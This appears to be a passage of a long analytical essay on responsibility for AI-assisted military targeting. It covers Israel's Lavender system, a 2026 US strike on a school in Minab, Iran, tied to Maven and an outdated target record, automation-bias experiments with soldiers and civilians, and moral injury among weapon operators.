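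The check for sex could catch only a few kinds of error. A man would still have passed if Lavender had misidentified him as another man, or had marked him when he had no real connection to an armed group. A reviewer who checked only the target's sex could veto any strike but had almost no information that would give him a reason to.

The Israeli military rejects this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. The military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Conversation, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied the claims about permitted civilian deaths.

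Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both sides describe software that gathers data for a first look, and asks what vetting happens afterwards. An army can require independent examination and still have staff who spend 20 seconds on it. The approvers had real control if they followed the rule, but very little if the officers are right. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully do so without access to the systems. Testimony from six people with direct experience is significant evidence about practice in their own units, but weaker evidence about the army as a whole.

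### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times reports that UN and Iranian officials gave at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. In March, Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) put the number at 175 or more. The Pentagon has not published its own count.

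The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American targeting records still listed the school as a Guard facility, although satellite images had shown a different use for years. By 2017 the school apparently had walls and entrances separating it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

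In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged a note about them in a system that had no connection to the main target database, and the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office warned of long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

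In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. Centcom's staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the others, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier wars, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The site then went through further human review, and according to the New Indian Express, confidence that it was military remained high throughout.

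Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Still, anyone who believed the software was checking the records had less reason to do so themselves.

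Two other checks might have helped. The first was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, although no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90%, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved the team in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. The second check was an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started that procedure.

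### Was the AI to blame?

Reporting does not establish that AI chose the school. Maven recommended the site for the first day, but the false classification was already in a record that people had made and failed to update. For this reason, the former military officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed intelligence work done by people. They also argued that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard compound was a fixed site that had probably long been on Centcom's list.

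They have a strong case, because human reviewers had missed the error for years, long before anyone had to approve 1,000 targets in a hurry. A slower procedure without Maven might have missed it again. AI could have prevented the strike, since software can compare satellite images and search public information faster than an analyst can, including the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that he suspected a strike on outdated coordinates rather than a malfunction, although he had no inside knowledge of the case.

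The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation in September agreed that the record was out of date, but they also said that some staff had relied too much on Maven. A system can contribute to an error it did not create by passing it along quickly and giving people the impression that somebody has checked it. Experiments on automation bias suggest this is plausible but can't show that it happened at Centcom. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one earlier.

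Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an advocacy article, relays a CNN report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated targeting data. If this is correct, some of the people who approved the strike went ahead despite having a reason to doubt the record, so it is harder to say they lacked knowledge. This would conflict with the account of high confidence at every stage, unless the warnings were about old data in general and did not mention this site. The Pentagon's report could settle the question, but it has not been published.

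### Evidence from Somalia

Better use of AI might have saved the school, but an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars in November, examines harm from American strikes starting in December 2017. American special forces in Somalia received Maven's image-recognition software that month, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI.

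The study is evidence against confident claims that AI had already made American strikes safer, but it is much weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest. Other things may also have changed. If commanders ordered twice as many strikes and each was as harmful as before, civilian deaths would double even if Maven made no difference. Changes in the rules for strikes or in where the fighting took place could also have increased deaths.

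Shabibi also describes an individual strike in Syria that shows more clearly how a detection can influence a decision. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later said he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. It could not show what the men inside were doing there, and the commander had to judge that during a raid.

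### Control in pieces

Several people had some power to prevent the Minab strike, but perhaps none had all the parts of agency. The analyst in 2019 had the crucial knowledge but no authority over the target list. An officer reviewing targets in 2026 could have objected, but apparently did not know about the school. The database managers could have connected the databases years earlier, but would not have known which missed note would matter. Senior leaders decided how many targets to attack, how soon, and with how many civilian-harm specialists. Palantir could have built a check of old records sooner.

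This is *distributed agency*, in which different people hold the knowledge, the means and the freedom needed to change a decision. It makes the problem of many hands worse. Working out who contributed what is already difficult, and with distributed agency a group can have everything it needs to prevent a harm even though no individual in it does.

People can still be to blame when agency is distributed. They may be at fault for how they divided the work, for instance if they knew that analysts' notes did not reach the target database. Those who approved the strike may also have had ways to learn more. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. His criticism is fair if Centcom had time to vet the target and chose not to, but less fair to a junior reviewer who received a confidently worded record,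 a deadline and no access to the 2019 note.

Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former Centcom intelligence director, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", rather than a machine or an engineer. More than eight months after the Minab strike, there was little sign of this happening, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began investigating in March. By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while a spokesperson said it was still under way. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Their finding does not settle whether a court could convict anyone.

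In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon give its final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but Congress was still negotiating the text. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send a resolution to impeach Hegseth to a committee, effectively killing it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. The resolution had eight counts, mostly about the conduct of the war, and The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) reports that it cited the cuts to the civilian-harm office. Democrats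 could try again to impeach him when they take control in January.

So far, Minab is an example of an accountability gap rather than a moral crumple zone, because neither a low-ranking approver nor anyone else has publicly taken the blame. That could change when the report appears. An inquiry that looked only at the final approvals would find officers who had the power to say no, and might conclude that they had control.

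### The approval button

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. One of them, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, spoke of an "approval button". The testimony was expert opinion, and no witness came from Centcom or Palantir. Still, an officer could have a working button and the authority not to press it, but no way to judge whether to approve the strike.

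Suppose that the officer receives the 1,000 recommendations from the earlier example. She knows that 100 are wrong, but she can't check any of them and they all look equally convincing. If she approves everything, she approves 100 wrong strikes. If she rejects everything, she also rejects 900 correct ones, and some of those targets may go on to kill people she was supposed to protect. She might try to be cautious by rejecting 30% of the list. But since she can't tell the recommendations apart, she is choosing at random:

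| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves everything | 100 approved | 900 approved | 10% |
| She rejects 30% at random | 70 approved, 30 rejected | 630 approved, 270 rejected | 10% |
| She can detect 30% of the errors | 70 approved, 30 rejected | 900 approved | About 7% |

The random review catches 30 errors, as many as the informed one. A commander who counted only the errors an officer caught, or only her rejections, could not tell which kind of review she had done. The informed officer is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one. If she were equally likely to reject either, her decisions would change how many strikes take place but not how likely each one is to be a mistake.

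In the dilemma of the *opaque recommendation*, an officer who cannot evaluate a recommendation has to trust or reject it without adequate reasons for either. If she approves the strike and the target turns out to be a school, people will ask why she didn't question the recommendation, but if she refuses and an enemy unit escapes, they will ask what evidence she had against it.

One objection is that people often reasonably rely on things they can't evaluate. A doctor may trust a blood test without understanding the chemistry, because the test has a good record. An approver could similarly trust a system that had passed thorough tests on similar targets. If the tests were sound and the remaining error rate was acceptable, the objection is a good one, and she might not be at fault for a mistake. But she still couldn't tell from the average which recommendations were wrong. According to Ynetnews,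 the Israeli military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample and finding it 90% accurate. An officer who knew this would still have had no reason to treat any one name on the list differently from the next. Whoever adopted the system should also decide whether 90% is accurate enough to kill people on, and an approver should not have to decide that again in 20 seconds.

A confidence score beside each recommendation would help only if it were reliable. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. An officer who used that score to decide which targets to check would have done better to ignore it.

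Congress could ask the Pentagon how its approvers deal with this problem. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Useful answers would include how often approvers reject a recommendation, how often they are right, and what they can consult besides the file in front of them.

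An officer can sometimes check a target record against an outside source without understanding Maven. The school at Minab had its own website, so a search could have shown that the record might be wrong. Spending five minutes searching public sources for each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 83 hours, or a little over four hours if 20 teams split the work. Christo's analyst has no such easy check. She could ask for a translator and more time, but her commander decides whether she gets them.

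## What do experiments show about people who act on a machine's advice?

In experiments, people often abandon correct answers when a machine's advice contradicts them, but much less so when they can check the advice against evidence in front of them. In one simulation, participants felt less responsible for a crash only when the machine had left them a single option. People who judge a machine's war crime tend to blame both the machine and the commander who sent it. This evidence comes from volunteers and cadets in simulations and surveys, with nobody's life at stake.

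*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence. It can lead to two kinds of error. The drone supervisor makes an error of *commission* if her software labels a truck a rocket launcher and she accepts the label although she can see civilians in the back. She makes an error of *omission* if the software raises no alarm and she misses a drone turning towards a bus because she has stopped looking for herself. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgment. The experiments below mostly test errors of commission.

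### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know its answers were random.

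When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of rounds, but after a disagreement only 54% of their final answers were right. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67% of their answers when a robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 68% of their answers when the humanlike robot disagreed, and 65% when a plain machine did so through a text box.

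Participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident in an answer they kept after the robot agreed with it, although the robot's agreement was just as random. If the same happens to officers who approve targets, their confidence in a target is poor evidence that they have checked it.

It isn't always irrational to give way to a machine. Suppose a participant is 55% sure of her answer and believes that the robot is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the robot is right when it disagrees with her is

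(0.45 × 0.75) / (0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71

Given those beliefs, she should change her answer. Her mistake is thinking that the robot is right 75% of the time, when it is guessing. The actual participants were on average about 55% confident in their first answers, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to correct that belief.

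Holbrook and colleagues' participants had as much time as they wanted to give a first answer, but they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The researchers suggest that people might defer less if they had to deliberate before seeing the advice, but committing to a first answer is not enough when people have no further evidence to support it.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting procedures. Participants had to remember a symbol, whereas a target analyst can usually go back to the file. However, in both the task and real operations, the person often has to decide without ever finding out whether the machine was right.

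### Friend or foe

In a much larger study, participants could check the advice they were given. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

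People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They measured background by combining knowledge with experience and familiarity, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions in the AI quiz correctly. The results for people with the most background are therefore weak evidence of how experts would behave.

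Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from Kahn and Horowitz's earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials.

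The 45% figure probably doesn't show strong distrust of algorithms, because it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the participant sensibly kept it. Kahn and colleagues say they selected only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their analysis counts 1,592 trials. That is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which was roughly 1,580 (702 people with five rounds each, and advice in about 45% of them). They also acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

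The same way of counting makes automation bias look rarer than it was. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Even these rates may be too low, because people whose first answer was wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. In practice rounds, the civilians identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the main task were about as accurate, the civilians gave up about 35% of their correct answers after wrong advice (18.2 / 0.52) and the cadets about 11% (8.3 / 0.77).

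The cadets also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Training may explain this, since West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decision-making. But the groups differed in other ways too. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

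### Shoot or hold fire

Experiments at the University of New South Wales in Canberra found no clear effect of AI advice. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked Australian trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, an actor produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect on-screen labels that imitated those of recognition software, and others had no labels.

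In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels had no statistically significant effect. For one set of clips, trainees decided correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with no labels and 76% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. Accuracy fell, but the labels still had no significant effect.

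The trainees did need help recognizing the harmless object in the first set of clips, an oddly shaped camera. When the footage was clear, the actor wore a military uniform and the label was wrong, the researchers' statistical model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94% if he held a rifle but only 32% if he held the camera, so trainees would usually have shot the man with the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions overall, although the model did not test whether they helped with the camera specifically.

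The second round is too small to show that labels have no effect on people who cannot see well. Each of the 27 trainees saw six clips from each set, which gives 162 decisions per set, or about 54 for each kind of label. If five or six of those decisions had gone the other way, a result would have moved by ten percentage points. The trainees reported more influence when the picture was poor. In 45% of responses about wrong labels on blurred footage, they said the labels had made the decision worse, compared with 34% when the picture was clear. But people don't always know what influenced them, and most of these trainees were confident even when they had made the wrong decision.

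### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they could check | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in a laboratory, 423 online | Their memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | Accuracy fell by 18 and 24 percentage points when the robot disagreed at random |
| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | 236 cadets, 702 young civilians | The shape of an aircraft, for up to 10 seconds | Cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of trials with wrong advice, civilians in 18% |
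| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 54 and 27 trainee officers | A video of a person, for about 20 seconds | No significant effect |

The table suggests that people resist wrong advice when they can check it. Individual answers in Holbrook's first experiment fit this explanation. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. The explanation is still uncertain because the three studies also differed in participants and in how they presented the advice.

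People may also trust a machine less after seeing it make mistakes. The Australian trainees could often see when a label was wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Holbrook's participants never found out that the robot was guessing. A system that is nearly always right could be more dangerous in this respect than a poor one. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

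An officer who approves targets from a file is probably more like Holbrook's participants than the Australian gunners. The analyst in Airwars' story about Christo could not understand the dialect of the message that made his case urgent, and nobody would tell her whether the last person she confirmed had been a fighter. A drone supervisor with a clear view of a truck is more like the gunners, at least until the link degrades.

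### Advice without a right answer

Some military decisions have no answer that a person could check. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a study of 62 American military cadets who worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets faced a dilemma with five options. At one extreme they would sacrifice soldiers to save all the civilians, and at the other they would sacrifice civilians to save all the soldiers.

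The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice (49% with the robot adviser and 48% with the human one). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start.

Several cadets who had worked with the robot wrote that they did not trust a machine's moral judgment. But cadets in the robot group were, overall, about as likely to change their choice as those with a human adviser. The human group was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and no group answered the questions again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. Changing one's mind also doesn't show a lack of agency, since good advice can draw attention to something a person had overlooked. The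 second reversal is more worrying, because it suggests that whoever decides which consideration an adviser raises last could strongly influence the choice.

### Who feels responsible?

A person can follow a machine's advice and still feel that the decision was hers. Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an event the *sense of agency*, and they measure it in two main ways.

The first method is to ask participants to rate statements about their control or responsibility, often on a scale from 1 to 7. This is simple, but it depends on people knowing what they feel and being willing to report it. An officer may say she takes full responsibility because officers are supposed to say so, even if she doesn't feel responsible.

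In the second method, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the interval between them. People usually judge the interval to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when a device moved their finger, an effect called *intentional binding*. Suppose the real interval is 250 milliseconds, and people estimate 180 after a free press and 240 after a forced one. If their average estimate rose from 180 to 220 when an AI recommended the press, a researcher might infer that they felt less agency.

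With the second method, participants can't easily give the answer they think is respectable. But psychologists dispute whether the shorter interval reflects a feeling of control or just a belief that one event caused the other. The method also concerns a moment after a key press, whereas an officer may not learn what her approval led to until hours later.

In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one available action rated themselves as less responsible for the final crash than participants with more options did. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

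The participants with one option were like an officer with an approval button, because they could only accept or reject the machine's choice. They rejected it in about 3% of decisions. The comparison has limits, since rejecting the action did nothing to help the drone, whereas an officer who rejects a target prevents a strike. In the first nine emergencies, the only available action was always correct, so these participants had made fewer mistakes than the others before the final crash. That record, as well as the lack of choice, may have made them feel less responsible.

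It is unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that judgments of the AI did not differ between the groups, but their detailed results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly.

*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes two studies of what influences a driver's decision to take over from an automated car. In the first, people who trusted the automation more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Participants generally accepted that they were responsible when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

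The article suggests that many users may feel encouraged to shun responsibility. This goes further than the result, because the participants said they accepted responsibility. A simpler reading is that feeling responsible does not by itself make someone ready to act. A driver may believe she is responsible for the car and still not be watching the road. The study measured intentions, and a driver who intends to take over may still not do so in time.

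People may also defer to a machine to feel less guilty if things go wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this *moral buffering*. They propose testing for it in scenarios where participants believe that mistakes would have grave consequences, which their own experiments did not do.

### Whom do other people blame?

Other people may judge an operator's responsibility differently from how she feels about it herself. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested outsiders' judgments with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read a story taken from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest read that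 it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

In the United States and Germany, participants' average rating of the AI pilot's moral responsibility was significantly above the middle of the scale. In Japan it was close to the middle, which is still far from a refusal to blame a machine. These results contrast with Sparrow's claim that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible robot. Participants had already rated *causal* responsibility separately and gave different ratings for it, so they were probably not confusing the two.

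People in all three countries blamed the AI pilot less than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They blamed the general more when he had sent an AI pilot, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively. The average rating for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two stories. People therefore seem to have moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general, without reducing the total by much.

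People judged the general more harshly when his pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human, but they blamed the general with the AI pilot less than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, which is true only in comparison with that human pilot. They also cite an experiment by Till Feier and colleagues in which superiors avoided more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person. So people don't always judge a superior more harshly for relying on a machine, and the result may depend on the task or on whether they are assigning blame or punishment.

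A commander might exploit people's willingness to blame machines by presenting a strike as the AI's decision. Kneer and Christen call this a serious threat, but they did not test it. Their participants read a neutral story in which nobody tried to shift the blame.

The story also has no equivalent of the drone supervisor, since the general chose the mission and nobody with less authority was monitoring the aircraft and able to abort. The two versions changed the pilot but not whether anyone could have stopped the bombing, so they cannot show whether people treat such supervisors as moral crumple zones.

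Testing that would be fairly simple. Participants could read about the supervisor and the truck in one of four versions:

| | Her abort could have arrived in time | Her abort could not have arrived in time |
|---|---|---|
| She pressed abort | The button failed | The drone hit the truck before the signal reached it |
| She did not press abort | She could have prevented the strike | Nothing she did would have mattered |

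If people blamed her much more for failing to press a useful button than a useless one, they would be taking her control into account. About equal blame would mean they were judging her by her job description or by the outcome. Faas and colleagues came close to testing this by varying the number of options, but their participants judged themselves, and they did not compare a crash that people could have prevented with one they could not.

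### Trained crews and real stakes

None of these experiments tested a qualified crew using its own system in real operations. The West Point cadets got a course bonus worth 0.1% of the available points for completing the survey, whatever answers they gave. A real approver may face an angry commander if she rejects too many targets, or an inquiry if she approves the wrong one. Those pressures could make her more careful, or more inclined to choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards.

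The effect of military training is also hard to predict. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but the Army had trained its Patriot crews in 2003 to trust their system and react quickly. The content of the training probably matters more than a military background. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could also make staff rely too heavily on an AI, even if no individual is biased, and that researchers could test this with teams in a laboratory.

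The experiments were also short. Even the cadets who spent three months with an adviser made all their measured decisions in a single session. An operator who has watched a system get thousands of cases right may react to its next mistake differently from someone who started using it ten minutes ago. Armed forces could study this without endangering anyone by inserting false targets into long exercises and recording which ones experienced crews reject. They would also need to include correct targets that look doubtful, to tell good judgment from indiscriminate rejection.

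## What does witnessing harm they could not prevent do to operators?

People who watch a weapon kill civilians may suffer lasting guilt, shame or anger even if they had no way to stop it. There is good reason to expect this among supervisors of autonomous weapons, but nobody appears to have studied these supervisors directly. Alexander (2025) writes in *Conscientious Centaurs* that the only data on moral distress from such technologies come from the crews of remotely piloted drones, who fire the weapons themselves. Some studies find more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in other military aircrews, and others find no difference.

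### Guilt and betrayal

The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term *moral injury* after treating American veterans of the Vietnam War. He attributed it to a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues instead traced moral injury to doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate a person's deeply held moral beliefs.

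The supervisor of the three drones could be injured in either way. She saw the attack on the truck and failed to prevent it, which fits Litz's account. Her commander also gave her an abort link he knew was slow, which fits Shay's. She might feel guilt about the people in the truck and anger at the commander. Telling her that she was not to blame might ease the guilt, but it would not ease the anger and could make it worse.

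Litz's account also covers people who never see the strike. The analyst who logged a note about the Minab site in 2019 may have learned years later that American missiles had hit the school there. No public account describes how the analyst reacted, but someone in that position could feel both that they should have done more and that the institution had let them down.

*Moral injury in modern warfare* (Braun, 2026) draws on clinical work with Israeli soldiers to distinguish moral injury, which is not a psychiatric diagnosis, from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). PTSD centres on fear and threat, while moral injury centres on responsibility, meaning and trust. After an ambush, a soldier with PTSD may have flashbacks and startle at loud noises, whereas a soldier with moral injury may have neither symptom but be unable to forgive herself. Guilt, shame and loss of trust occur in both, and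 one person can have both.

The difference matters for operators because many of them work far from the fighting. A supervisor at a console on another continent has less cause for fear because nobody is trying to kill her, but she can still feel guilty. Devitt adds that being safe can itself trouble remote operators, because it conflicts with what they and their colleagues believe about courage.

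Braun argues that the guilt in moral injury may come from sound values rather than distorted thinking. Clinicians should therefore acknowledge it, and they have no authority to declare a patient innocent or guilty. This argument needs qualifying for people who lacked control. The supervisor's horror at the deaths is sound, but the system's log may show that she could not have saved the people in the truck by reacting faster, as she believes. If it does, she should be told. Her distress may continue even then, since Gross (2024), in *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, calls moral injury the "pathological cousin" of agent-regret, the remorse people can feel for harm they caused without fault.

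### Taking part and looking on

Devitt uses the term *extreme moral witness* for an operator who intensely feels the target's humanity and finds that harming him conflicts with her moral beliefs. Drone crews can be in this position because they watch people for so long. The psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm told Military Times that many crews track a target for weeks or months, and sometimes for years. Over that time, they are likely to see him with his family. A former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, quoted by Alexander, said the fighting was 18 inches away from his crews, not 8,000 miles.

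Such an operator may have a clear picture, enough time and control of the weapon. Her distress comes from having taken part, so more control would not necessarily relieve it, and a clearer picture might make it worse. But crews need to watch closely to tell civilians from fighters, and this protects people on the ground even though it can injure the operator.

The drone supervisor is a different kind of witness. She may know nothing about the people in the truck until the drone turns towards them, and she did not choose them as a target. She may be injured by recognising a wrong, trying to stop it and failing, when stopping it was her job. Afterwards she may ask herself whether she pressed abort soon enough, or why she accepted a job where pressing it was useless. A faster link might have prevented both her injury and the harm to the people in the truck.

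An operator can be both kinds of witness within a minute. A drone pilot might fire at a fighter and then see a child run towards him while the missile is in the air. She took part in the attack, but once the child appears she may only be able to watch.

Devitt also describes operators who suffer moral injury because others blame them for a failure of the whole system. An inquiry that reprimands a supervisor could therefore cause her moral injury even if she had accepted that she could not have prevented the harm. She might see the reprimand as the institution's second betrayal, after the slow link.

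Devitt suggests using software to limit how long each operator sees disturbing footage, or to share the footage among a team. This seems safer after a strike, when staff assess the damage, than before it, because footage that distresses a supervisor before the strike may also give her a reason to abort.

### Will autonomous weapons spare people, dull them or bind them?

Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that if such weapons bore the burden of killing, "fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury," though he also thinks that someone should bear that burden. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar claim more confidently, in a passage quoted in Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion*, that these weapons can spare personnel the risk of moral injury even if the AI cannot solve complex ethical puzzles.

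This is most plausible for people whom the weapon removes from the killing altogether, such as a pilot who stays at home and neither fires nor watches. But a person on the loop still watches, and may watch more than before. Suppose ten pilots fly one drone each, and each pilot sees one strike a year go wrong. If one supervisor replaces them all and the drones make as many mistakes as the pilots did, fewer people are at risk, but the supervisor sees ten strikes a year go wrong.

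Renic and Schwarz fear that autonomous weapons will instead dull the conscience of the people who use them. They apply three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in mass violence. Under *authorisation*, people stop questioning violence that an authority approves, and an operator may treat a seemingly superior machine as such an authority. *Routinisation* divides killing into technical steps, leaving people fewer moments to ask whether it is right. *Dehumanisation* reduces the target to data and also affects the operator, who stops seeing herself as someone who makes choices. The operator would end up detached, with no sense of responsibility. Devitt calls this state *moral disengagement* and treats it as the opposite of moral injury.

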